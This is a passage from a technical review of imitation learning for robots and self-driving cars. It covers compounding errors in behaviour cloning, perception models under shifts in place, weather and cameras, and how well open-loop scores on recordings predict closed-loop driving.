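Ross and Bagnell showed that their bound was tight using an example that assumed a learner keeps making errors at rate $\varepsilon$. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning solves this example perfectly after a single demonstration. They therefore studied what any algorithm could achieve with $N$ demonstrations and $|S|$ possible states, and found that every algorithm has some problem on which it loses at least on the order of $|S|T^2/N$. This remains true if the learner can query the expert while it acts, so DAgger can't beat behaviour cloning in the worst case. The result is consistent with DAgger's bound, because in the hard problems an error in an unfamiliar state leads to lasting losses, so $u$ grows with $T$. If the learner knows exactly how actions change the state, as with an accurate simulator, an algorithm can reduce $T^2$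 to $T^{3/2}$.

In 2024 Foster and colleagues proved a more favourable result for discrete actions, such as moves in a board game or words in a text. The argument is simplest when the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. Each whole demonstration counts as one example, and the policy fails on it if it disagrees with the expert at any step. Demonstrations are independent of one another, so if the family of policies contains the expert's, standard theory gives a failure rate of about $\log|\Pi|/N$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the family. A failure can add loss on at most $T$ steps, so the loss grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$. If the total loss on a task has a fixed limit, for example 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the bound does not depend on $T$.

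This is consistent with the earlier bound, which holds $\varepsilon$ fixed as the task gets longer. Here a longer demonstration supplies more labelled steps for the same policy, so $\varepsilon$ falls as $T$ rises, which cancels one factor of $T$. In the setting of Rajaraman and colleagues, the right action in a given state may differ from one time step to the next, so the extra steps teach the learner nothing about the earlier ones and the bound is again quadratic in $T$.

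Foster's result also requires the policy family to contain the expert's policy. A human driver may hear a siren that no sensor on the car records, so no policy based on those sensors can match the driver. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested cloning on simulated robots where the expert had information that the learner lacked. Cloning's error grew strongly with task length, while DAgger's grew less. Earlier experiments with a family that could match the expert had found little growth. The lack of a matching policy may therefore matter more than a shortage of data.

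### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Steering angles and motor commands are continuous, so a policy can come very close to the expert's action but will almost never match it exactly. By the count above, nearly every step is a mistake and $\varepsilon$ is close to 1. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) therefore measured the size of the error instead and found that it can grow exponentially.

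Their main theorem concerns systems that look easy to control because the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. For some of these systems, a learned policy's error in use over $T$ steps is at least on the order of $1.05^{T}$ times its error on the expert's data, until it reaches a ceiling. This holds when the policy is a smooth function of the current state, with at most a fixed amount of added noise. A factor of 1.05 per step would turn an error of 1 millimetre into 13 centimetres after 100 steps and about 17 metres after 200.

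The proof again uses two worlds that can't be told apart from the data. In each world, the expert's corrections keep the system stable, but the same corrections would destabilise the other world. Making no corrections would keep both stable but would not imitate the expert. A smooth policy that imitates well must therefore destabilise at least one of them. When the system itself may be unstable, no algorithm that learns from expert demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in error. This growth can be avoided if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

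*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analysed two remedies that roboticists already used. In action chunking, the policy outputs a sequence of actions, and the robot carries out several before the policy uses a new observation. If the system is stable when left alone, deviations shrink while the chunk runs, and the flawed policy has fewer chances to amplify them. With long enough chunks, the policy's error when deployed is at most a constant times its error on the expert's data, however long the task. The theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues does not apply, because a chunked policy no longer depends only on the current state.

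A robot arm often meets the stability condition because a low-level controller pulls it towards each commanded position. In a simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks of predicted actions raised success sharply, but predicting long sequences and executing only the first action did not. Chunking made performance much worse on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller.

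For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues have the robot execute the expert's command plus random noise in some demonstrations, but record the clean command as the label, so the data show how the expert recovers from small disturbances. For smooth systems that the expert can stabilise, the error in use then grows at most linearly with $T$, relative to the error on the combined noisy and clean data. On HalfCheetah, this matched DAgger without running the learner during data collection, though adding noise to a car's steering in traffic is harder to justify.

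Researchers still dispute whether stability explains the success of chunking in practice. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) attributes most of the benefit to using older observations, from before the robot had drifted as far. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reduced compounding errors with more data and with HG-DAgger, which should have favored short chunks. But the best chunk length changed only modestly, and depended more on whether the expert's actions could be predicted from the current state alone. Compounding errors had a large effect only with the smallest dataset, which had 100 demonstrations. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) proposes checking the stability condition state by state, with disturbances about as large as the policy's typical error.

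### Copying the driver's last action

A policy can also learn the wrong rule and still score well on recordings. Suppose a driver presses or releases the brake twice a minute and the policy decides ten times a second. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action would agree with the driver on 598 of every 600 steps, but if it drove the car itself, it would never begin to brake. Repeating the previous action fails when the action has to change, such as at the start of a turn.

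de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, named this failure, in which a policy mistakes something that merely accompanies the expert's action for its cause. In their illustration, a camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian ahead. The rule also works on held-out recordings, because there the human is still braking. When the policy drives, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so it has no reason to start.

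To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of policies for simple control tasks and Atari games. These policies needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as policies without the extra input, or never did. In Pong, they had a lower validation loss but played worse. The paper also cites a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one that did not, but its driving distance was 145, compared with 269 for the other policy, and it had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. Collision counts varied widely between runs.

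A related failure is the inertia problem, which *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes in cloned driving policies. In recordings, a stopped car usually stays stopped at the next step, so a policy that receives its own speed as input may learn never to set off. Removing speed and past observations would prevent such shortcuts, but a policy needs past observations to keep track of things it can't currently see, such as a pedestrian behind a van.

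Researchers have tried to keep the history as input while discouraging the model from copying the previous action. *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists methods that remove traces of that action from the network's internal features, or give more weight to moments when the expert's action changes. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then used a few expert queries or trial runs to choose the subset. DAgger can also help, because labels on the learner's own states break the link between the last action and the right one.

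Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, consider the problem unsolved in general and describe a new case. They add a small network that corrects the output of a large, fixed robot policy. Its training label is the human operator's action minus the large policy's action. If the small network also receives the large policy's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly, and must then learn the operator's whole behaviour from a few corrections. Guo and colleagues prove that training with this input is equivalent to behaviour cloning, so more data can't remove the shortcut. They therefore withhold the input. They tested this on a real socket-insertion task with π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Two hours of human data raised the success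 rate from 10.0 to 53.3 per cent, a better result than HG-DAgger achieved.

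## Perception tested in new places, weather and camera set-ups

Roads, weather and sensors also change independently of the policy. To measure how much such a change worsens a perception model's performance, researchers train the model on one set of labelled recordings and score it on another. The test needs no vehicle or simulator, and other researchers can repeat it with the same files.

### Old test scores and new ones

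The early evidence came from image classifiers. In 2019, Recht and colleagues made ImageNet-V2, a new test set for ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs long used to compare classifiers. They followed the original procedure closely, but small remaining differences lowered accuracy substantially. The ranking of the models hardly changed. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that the accuracies of 219 ImageNet models on the two test sets lay almost exactly on a line ($R^2 = 0.996$).

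To look for such lines, Miller and colleagues trained many models on one distribution, tested each on fresh data from that distribution and on data from another, and plotted one accuracy against the other. Both axes use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stretches the region near 100 per cent. The relation is then

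$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}})=\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{old}}).$$

For example, with $\alpha=-0.5$ and $\beta=1$, a model with 95 per cent accuracy on the old data gets 87.4 per cent on the new data, and one with 98 per cent gets 94.0 per cent. Both models lose accuracy, but their ranking stays the same. The error bounds for shifted data do not predict this pattern.

The same team then tested models on WILDS, a 2021 benchmark of shifts that arise in real applications. For satellite images, with training data from 2002 to 2013 and test data from 2016 to 2018, the line fitted 162 models with an $R^2$ of 0.984. The fit was looser for wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations, with an $R^2$ of 0.881 for 66 models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.536 for 63 that were not, and each group had a different line. For tissue slides from a new hospital, there was no useful line. Models with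 95 per cent accuracy on slides from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing, to 95 per cent on slides from the new one. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

Where the line holds, a developer can choose a model by its ordinary test score. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of data from the same source only moved it along the line. The developer still needs some labelled images from the new place to locate the line and predict how accurate the chosen model will be there. In a case like the tissue slides, the ordinary score is nearly useless for choosing a model, and the developer can choose only by using labels from the new hospital.

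In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks in various configurations on satellite images. They added a misleading correlation between the region and the correct label, and corrupted labels at random with probability 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher accuracy on the training distribution went with lower accuracy on the WILDS test set. With clean labels, the relation was positive as usual. It also stayed positive, though weaker, when early stopping or other limits kept the networks from fitting all the noisy labels.

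To memorise a wrong label, a network has to rely on nuisance features, which are details of the image that have no bearing on the task, because the features that identify the object point to the right label. This does little harm while those details keep their usual distribution, but a shift in them can change the network's answer. Sanyal and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers under certain conditions, the chance of an error after a shift grows with the number of nuisance features the classifier uses. In their simulations, more training data raised accuracy on the familiar distribution but lowered it on the shifted one, because the share of wrong labels stayed constant and there were therefore more of them to memorise.

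Driving datasets should have far cleaner labels than this, and the researchers created the regional correlation themselves. But annotators do miss and misplace boxes, and a developer who always picks the model with the highest test score, among those that fit their training labels perfectly, could end up with one that performs poorly in a new city. Testing on a whole city kept out of training would expose the problem, while testing on a random sample of held-out images would not.

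### Detectors in another country

Most tests of this kind in driving use 3D object detectors, which place a box with a position, size and heading around each road user. A predicted box usually counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is high enough. IoU is the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. Average precision (AP) summarises how few false boxes the detector produces as it finds more of the real objects. A perfect score is 100, or 1 in papers that use fractions.

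Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, trained lidar detectors on each of five public datasets and tested them on all five. The KITTI data were collected in and around Karlsruhe, in clear weather and daylight, and the Waymo data in Phoenix, San Francisco and Mountain View. When tested on Waymo, on unobstructed cars within 30 metres, a detector trained on Waymo scored 85.3 AP and the same design trained on KITTI scored 11.9.

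The KITTI detector found American cars but drew the wrong boxes around them, and detectors from the other datasets did the same when tested on KITTI. Wang and colleagues lowered the required IoU from 0.7 and found that those detectors did about as well on KITTI as the local one once the threshold was below 0.4. A lidar measures only the near side of a car, so the detector has to infer the rest from its training data, and the best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup about 5 metres long, compared with about 4 metres for the best-selling car in Germany.

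A small error in size can make a detector fail the test. If it centres its box correctly on a 5-metre pickup but makes the box 4 metres long and 10 per cent too small in both width and height, the IoU is $0.8\times0.9\times0.9=0.65$ and the pickup counts as missed. In bird's-eye view, which ignores height, the IoU is 0.72 and the pickup counts as found. This is consistent with the smaller gap that Wang and colleagues measured in bird's-eye view, 45.2 against 90.1.

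Giving the KITTI detector's boxes the true sizes, without changing their centres or headings, raised its Waymo score from 11.9 to 77.1. The true sizes aren't available in practice, so Wang and colleagues also tried practical corrections. Adding the average difference in car size to every predicted box gave only 16.2, because the detector had already adjusted its boxes a little and the addition made them too large. Resizing the cars in the German recordings, including their lidar points, and then training further gave 53.3 without any labelled American scenes. Training further on ten labelled Waymo scenes gave 70.9. Much of this shift was a difference in the average length, width and height of cars, although domain adaptation theory also allows for shifts that no amount of unlabelled data can reveal.

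Better sensors can also hide a weakness in the training data, or the reverse. The detector trained on nuScenes, which has a sparse 32-beam lidar, scored 73.4 in bird's-eye view on nuScenes but 78.8 on Waymo and 89.0 on Lyft, where the lidar is denser. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) points out that earlier work had largely overlooked the number and placement of lidars, which a commercial bus, for example, may carry at its corners instead of on the roof. Successful transfer between one pair of datasets is also weak evidence that transfer will succeed between another. For lidar models that label every point, *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026) found that results depended strongly on which two of KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo were used for training and testing.

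Changing the camera can also cause errors in estimated distance, because cameras do not measure distance directly. An object of height $H$ at distance $d$ spans $fH/d$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. The front camera has a focal length of 1,266 pixels in nuScenes and 2,059 in Waymo. A car 1.5 metres tall therefore spans about 103 pixels at 30 metres in Waymo, but at 18 metres in nuScenes. A detector trained on nuScenes that judged distance by pixel height alone would place the Waymo car about 12 metres too close.

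In *MAGneT-3D*, Kotb, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that use video from a single camera on nuScenes, Waymo, Lyft and ONCE, a Chinese dataset. Their main measure is the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines average precision with errors in position, size and orientation. After training on nuScenes, StreamPETR, a widely used design, scored 28.5 on that dataset and an average of 12.1 on the other three.

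Part of the loss came from how StreamPETR searches for objects. It starts from candidate positions fixed during training, then adjusts them slightly to fit the image. Training on nuScenes leaves these candidates within the nuScenes camera's field of view. The objects in ONCE spread over 92.3 degrees, but StreamPETR's detections covered only 72.6, so it missed objects at the edges of the image. Kotb and colleagues replaced the fixed candidates with ones computed from each image, and expressed depth and object size relative to the focal length. Their detector scored 32.9 on nuScenes and 18.6 elsewhere, a clear improvement, though the second score is still little more than half the first.

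Their results also suggest that accuracy on the line may not hold for these detectors. After training on Waymo, StreamPETR, Sparse4D v3 and Far3D scored 38.0, 38.9 and 39.6 on Waymo. On the other datasets they averaged 9.5, 8.6 and 7.5, which reverses their ranking. Choosing the model with the highest Waymo score would have meant choosing the one that did worst on the other datasets, though three models with nearly equal Waymo scores cannot establish a trend.

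Retraining can recover much of the accuracy that a detector loses on a new dataset. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) collected results for one camera detector on Waymo. The detector's mean average precision (mAP) was 0.552 after training on Waymo and 0.040 after training on nuScenes. CoIn3D, a 2026 method that retrains the detector with synthesised views for other camera arrangements, reached 0.381 without training on Waymo.

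### Weather, dirt and misaligned sensors

A new place changes what is in front of the sensors, while weather and faults can also change the measurements themselves. Fog washes out a camera image, low sun causes glare, and dirt or water on the lens hides part of the view. A lidar times the echoes of laser pulses. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) describes how bad weather weakens these pulses, so objects return fewer points, and how airborne particles return echoes that appear as points in empty air. *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020), which presents winter recordings, notes that snow also builds up on the sensor optics.

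Radar waves are much longer than light waves and pass through fog and rain. But radar measures angles coarsely and returns few points from a pedestrian or cyclist. It can also register false echoes from waves that have bounced off several surfaces.

Combining data from a car's sensors requires knowing where each one points and when it took its reading. Errors in either can misalign the data even when each sensor works perfectly on its own. If a camera's assumed direction is wrong by 1 degree, an object 50 metres away appears about 0.9 metres to one side of its lidar points. If two sensors' clocks differ by a tenth of a second, a car crossing at 15 metres a second moves 1.5 metres between the two readings.

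Many benchmarks imitate these problems by altering clean recordings. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses KITTI-C, which has 27 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The weather tests in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) simulate fog by changing the camera image, removing lidar points (more of them at greater range) and dimming the rest. Simulated rain removes points at random and jitters the others, snow adds false points, and night changes only the camera image. To simulate sensor faults, *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) adds water drops to the lens, covers 60 per cent of the image, reduces the lidar to 8 beams, or misaligns the sensors by 2 degrees and 20 centimetres.

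*MambaFusion* (2026) measured the effect of calibration errors alone on a detector that combines cameras and lidar. An error of 0.5 degrees and 5 centimetres in the camera's assumed pose lowered the detector's nuScenes detection score (NDS) from 73.2 to 70.8, and doubling the error lowered it to 67.9. With a module that aligns the features from the two sensors, the larger error lowered the score by 3.2 points instead of 5.3.

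The effects of other faults vary greatly between designs. The model in *TFusionOcc* (2026), which predicts what occupies each part of the space around a car, coped well with failed cameras, lost frames and simulated fog, but degraded markedly in simulated snow. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports that BEVFusion, a popular way of combining cameras and lidar, missed even large objects in the heaviest simulated fog. These findings are not enough to rank the designs. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) warns that published scores from different benchmarks are not directly comparable, because the benchmarks differ in how they create faults, their severity levels and their scoring software.

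Data from real bad weather is harder to collect. The K-Radar dataset contains camera, lidar and radar recordings from several kinds of weather. In *RADE-Net*, Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues (2026) compared how well detectors find the ordinary passenger cars in this dataset. The table gives the average precision for four of the detectors.

| Detector | Sensors | Normal | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Heavy snow |
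|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel-RCNN | Lidar | 81.8 | 48.8 | 47.1 | 46.9 | 37.2 |
| MixedFusion | Camera and lidar | 84.5 | 53.3 | 55.3 | 49.6 | 44.9 |
| DPFT | Camera and radar | 55.7 | 63.1 | 49.0 | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| RADE-Net | Radar | 60.7 | 85.4 | 55.4 | 63.6 | 67.6 |

The lidar detector loses more than half its score in heavy snow, and adding a camera helps only a little. RADE-Net, a radar detector developed by Leitgeb and colleagues, scores higher than both in bad weather. Infineon, which makes radar chips, supported the work. The scores depend on a lenient overlap threshold, and raising the required IoU from 0.3 to 0.5 cut RADE-Net's overall score from 64.1 to 39.0. When the team trained it on several kinds of road user, it scored only 5.4 on pedestrians and 1.5 on bicycles, so it could not replace the other sensors.

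Radar also appears to work better in fog than in normal weather, which no property of fog explains. Leitgeb and colleagues attribute this to differences between the recordings in the number and distances of labelled objects. The same differences must affect the lidar figures, so the table does not isolate the effect of weather on either sensor. K-Radar's weather labels also do not record how much the camera's view was obscured. According to *RAF* (2026), the camera has a clear view throughout 21 of the 58 sequences and no view of any object in 9, while the other 28 contain partly blocked images.

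In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) trained five lidar detectors on clear-weather KITTI and tested them on WADS-3D, a set of winter recordings from Michigan's Upper Peninsula. They sorted the frames by the number of points from falling snow and, surprisingly, found that all five detectors did better in heavier snow. The pattern also appeared, less consistently, in the Canadian recordings.

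On WADS-3D, average precision for cars increased with the amount of snowfall, even after Yang and Bos filtered out the snowflakes. Filtering raised average precision by 6.72 on average, so the falling snow itself was not helping. Cars in the snowier frames returned more lidar points although they were no closer, probably because snow was lying on them. This snow makes the cars bigger and scatters light in all directions, whereas smooth paint can reflect a pulse that hits at an angle away from the sensor. The study covered only cars, so the benefit may not extend to pedestrians.

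Adding artificial snow to a clear recording keeps the scene the same, so any drop in performance comes from the added snow. However, most simulations put snow in the air but not on the cars. Recordings made in real snow include every effect, but their scenes differ from the clear ones in other ways. Some datasets are designed to avoid this trade-off. CADC+ pairs snowy drives with clear ones, and the DENSE dataset includes 1,500 samples from a fog chamber as well as recordings from the road.

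A comparison across datasets can mix all these causes together. In *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), a detector trained on clear-weather KITTI data scored 6.8 for cars in the Canadian snow on one measure of accuracy, while a detector trained on the snowy recordings scored 47.9. The difference can't be attributed to snow alone, because the Canadian lidar has 32 channels where KITTI's has 64, and Yang and Bos found that the Canadian cars are longer and wider. A difference in car size was enough to make Wang's detectors fail in fine weather.

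### A released detector on a new set of cameras

Separating such causes requires changing one thing at a time. Zhu and colleagues, at Toyota's North American research division and the University of North Texas, did this in a project called Released-to-Real. They ran StreamPETR, with its public nuScenes weights, on recordings from three rigs with one, four and five cameras. They supplied the correct calibration for each rig (the position, direction and optics of every camera). On the five-camera rig, StreamPETR's mAP for vehicles was 0.041.

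They then made three corrections without retraining the network or using any labels from the new vehicles. The table shows the vehicle mAP as they added each correction in turn.

| Setting | One camera | Five cameras |
|---|---|---|
| As released, with correct calibration | 0.014 | 0.041 |
| Images re-rendered to match the nuScenes cameras | 0.211 | 0.200 |
| Correction for camera height | 0.243 | 0.207 |
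| Correction for frame rate | 0.475 | 0.420 |

Re-rendering resamples each image to look as if a nuScenes camera in the same mounting position had taken it. This mattered so much because StreamPETR receives the camera geometry as an extra input, which it learned to interpret with only one set of cameras. It does not use the calibration to look up where a point in space appears in the image. Sparse4D v3, a detector that does, began at 0.392 on the one-camera rig, where StreamPETR began at 0.014.

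The other two corrections address assumptions that remained inside the network. To find the one about height, Zhu and colleagues fed StreamPETR random noise and real photographs with scrambled Fourier phases. Scrambling keeps the overall mix of fine and coarse detail but destroys the layout, so neither kind of image contained a scene. Across these images, the network's internal features shared a pattern that varied mainly with the image row and could not have come from a road or a car.

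A row can stand for a distance if the camera height never changes. A level camera at height $h$ above a flat road sees a point on the road at distance $d$ a number of pixels

$$y=\frac{fh}{d}$$

below the horizon. The nuScenes cameras sit roughly 1.5 metres above the ground and those on the five-camera rig about 1.75. From the higher position, a point 20 metres away appears where a point 17 metres away would appear in nuScenes. A network that relied on rows alone would therefore underestimate distances by about 14 per cent.

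The measured error was smaller, with StreamPETR's median estimate at 92 per cent of the true distance for vehicles within 10 metres on the one-camera rig. Zhu and colleagues took the row pattern out of the features, stretched the part below the horizon to suit the new height, and put it back. The median rose to 95 per cent, which confirmed that the pattern affected the distance estimates. However, the correction raised mAP on the five-camera rig by only 0.007.

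The frame-rate assumption hurt performance more. Both detectors keep a memory of earlier frames and were trained on nuScenes frames half a second apart, but the Toyota rigs record a frame every tenth of a second. Sparse4D v3 shows the problem most clearly, because it updates an object's speed by dividing a correction in the object's position by the time between frames. A position error of 5 centimetres becomes a speed error of 0.1 metres a second when frames are half a second apart, and 0.5 metres a second when they are a tenth of a second apart.

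Zhu and colleagues tested this by changing only the interval between updates. At ten updates a second, Sparse4D v3 estimated a median speed of 0.41 metres a second for parked vehicles. At two updates a second, this false motion disappeared. When they kept the images from the slower rate but labelled them as a tenth of a second apart, the false motion returned at 1.90 metres a second.

StreamPETR has no such explicit formula, but at the higher rate its memory covers a much shorter time. Zhu and colleagues examined this in a separately trained version of StreamPETR from Autoware, an open-source driving system. Changing only the time stamps did not help, and extending the memory further back helped only a little. Writing to the memory every half-second raised the vehicle mAP from 0.420 to 0.481. For the nuScenes version in the table, they ran five memories with staggered starts, each updated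 twice a second, so the detector could still produce results for every frame.

They added the corrections in a fixed order, so the table doesn't show what each would have achieved alone. The height correction, for example, might matter more once the frame rate is right. They also didn't train a detector on the new rigs for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains. The ground-truth boxes came from lidar tracks reviewed by an AI agent and may contain errors. These limitations don't cast doubt on the main finding that a detector can receive the correct calibration and still process the images as if they came from its old cameras.

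### What the recording leaves out

All these tests are open-loop, so the detections are scored on recorded data and do not control a car. A missed pedestrian or a phantom obstacle lowers average precision, but the tests do not measure the consequences for driving, such as failing to brake or stopping with another vehicle close behind. Average precision also gives a parked car across the street the same weight as one stopped directly ahead. As in imitation learning, the recordings contain few of the views a car would have after its own mistakes.

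As part of the Toyota project, Zhu and colleagues tested how well detection scores predict driving performance. They passed detections to two planners, which controlled a simulated car for 16 seconds at a time while other road users followed their recorded paths. Correcting StreamPETR raised its vehicle mAP on these events from 0.029 to 0.450. With PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, the share of events without a collision or other failure rose from 71.4 to 79.9 per cent, compared with 89.7 per cent with perfect detections.

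The corrections nearly doubled the Autoware detector's mAP, from 0.204 to 0.405. PDM-Closed again did better, but the success rate of Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, fell from 59.4 to 58.9 per cent. With perfect detections, Diffusion Planner's success rate was only 56.8 per cent, lower than the 60.7 per cent it achieved with the corrected StreamPETR.

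## Driving models scored on recordings and then allowed to drive

The Toyota tests showed that a car can detect more objects without driving any better. An end-to-end model outputs a planned path, so researchers can score the path directly instead of the detections. Open-loop tests on recordings are quick and give the same result every time, while closed-loop tests in a simulator take hours per model and their results vary between runs. Developers therefore compare their models mainly on recordings, and how well those scores predict driving depends on what they measure.

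### Distance from the human path

The simplest score is displacement error, the average distance between where the model plans to be and where the human driver was at the same moments. For a plan with $K$ points $\hat p_k$ and a recorded path $p_k$,

$$E=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert\hat p_k-p_k\rVert .$$

On nuScenes, models usually plan six points over the next three seconds. The score is based on the distance between these points and the human driver's path. Computing it requires no map or simulator, but it penalises any departure from that path, even a safe one. For example, a safe plan that stops 2 metres short of where the driver stopped scores worse than one that ends half a metre to the side, with a wheel on the kerb.

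Two studies from 2023 showed that a low error on recorded drives can be weak evidence that a model can drive. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) at Baidu trained a small network with no camera or lidar input. It received only 21 numbers, 18 for the car's recent path, speed and acceleration and 3 for a command to go left, right or straight on. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, an end-to-end network that uses cameras all around the car. Zhai and colleagues called their network "an impractical toy". Two inputs made the task too easy, because a human had driven the recent path and the command came from the future part of the recording. The command was "left" if the car ended up more than 2 metres to the left within three seconds.

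In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the recent path from the inputs and still got an error of 0.35 metres. Continuing straight at the current speed gave an error of 0.83 metres. That was lower than the 1.03 metres of UniAD, another well-known camera-based network, when UniAD did not receive the car's speed. Going straight scores well because 73.9 per cent of nuScenes is straight driving.

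VAD had learned much the same shortcut. When Li and colleagues replaced its camera images with blank ones, its detections failed completely but its plans hardly changed. When they set its speed input to 100 metres a second, the plans became wildly impractical. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports that setting the speed to zero raised VAD's error by more than 800 per cent. Relying on the recorded speed is like repeating the driver's last action, as the cloned policies do, because the speed reflects decisions the human has already made.

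This shortcut fails in harder scenes. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 15 Beijing intersections in CARLA, an open-source simulator, and replayed traffic that roadside cameras had recorded there. After retraining on these scenes, the Baidu network had an error of 8.36 metres and succeeded on 1 per cent of the closed-loop drives. Displacement error could therefore reveal a model that ignored the road, but the model with the lowest error was still not the best driver. VAD had the lowest error, 0.89 metres, and succeeded on 35 per cent of drives, while UniAD had an error of 1.08 metres and succeeded on 47 per cent.

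### The NAVSIM score

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that scores a plan by its likely consequences instead of its distance from the human path. The driving model receives up to 1.5 seconds of recent real sensor data, the car's speed and acceleration, and a direction to follow. It outputs a path for the next four seconds. Software moves a simple model of the car along that path, on a map where all other road users follow their recorded tracks.

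The driving model gets no new images during those four seconds, and the other road users do not react to the car. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey, therefore classify the test as open-loop. The score for one scene is

$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

The name stands for Predictive Driver Model Score, and each part lies between 0 and 1:

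- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what the rule-based planner PDM-Closed could safely cover.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car comes so close to another vehicle that holding its speed and heading would soon cause a crash.
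- C (comfort) depends on whether acceleration, and the rate at which it changes, stay within set limits.

A plan that covers 80 per cent of the possible distance and is otherwise perfect scores 11/12, or 0.92. A plan that leaves the road scores 0, however close it stays to the human path. But a car that stands still at a clear green light, safely and comfortably, scores 7/12, or 0.58. The benchmark averages these scores over all scenes. *S2Planner* (2026) points out that putting the average of each part into the formula gives a different result, because the formula multiplies parts together.

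NAVSIM also excludes easy scenes. On the full dataset, a baseline that held speed and heading constant scored 79 per cent, compared with 91 for the human driver. The benchmark leaves out scenes in which this baseline scored above 80 per cent and scenes in which the human scored below 80. On the remaining scenes, the baseline scored 22 per cent and the human 95.

A second version of the benchmark adds checks on traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. This version also includes scenes in which the car is shifted or rotated from its recorded position, according to *Driving on Registers* (2026). Leading models now score within a few points of one another, and Yang and colleagues warn that such small differences are hard to interpret. Some developers also use the score as a training reward, which makes it a less independent measure of driving.

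### Scores from closed-loop driving

Bench2Drive tests models in CARLA, where other vehicles react to the car. As *iPad* (2025) describes it, the benchmark has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each containing a safety-critical situation that tests merging, overtaking, emergency braking, yielding or obeying traffic signs. The driving score averages, over $n$ routes, the percentage of each route that the car completes, $\text{RC}_i$, multiplied by a penalty factor $p_{ij}$ for each infraction:

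$$\text{DS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{RC}_i\prod_{j}p_{ij}.$$

The Bosch study *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the penalty factors as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes a route but hits another vehicle and runs a red light scores $100\times0.6\times0.7=42$. A second measure, the success rate, is the share of routes the car completes without any infraction.

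The CARLA leaderboard's rules multiply the score by 0.7 each time the car drives too slowly, while Bench2Drive's own rules report speed separately and allow more time. Switching from the CARLA rules to Bench2Drive's raises the score of a model called Hydra-NeXt from 65.9 to 73.9.

CARLA's images look like those from a computer game. Newer simulators, including HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey, reconstruct scenes from the logs of real drives and can render photorealistic camera images from positions the recording car never occupied. A model can therefore drive for 20 to 100 seconds and receive images that show where its own steering has taken the car.

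### The Bosch comparison

Wang and colleagues at Bosch collected published figures for methods that researchers had tested both on recordings and in closed loop, to find out whether the first results predict the second. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the methods in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated. A useful error measure should have a correlation near −1 with the driving score.

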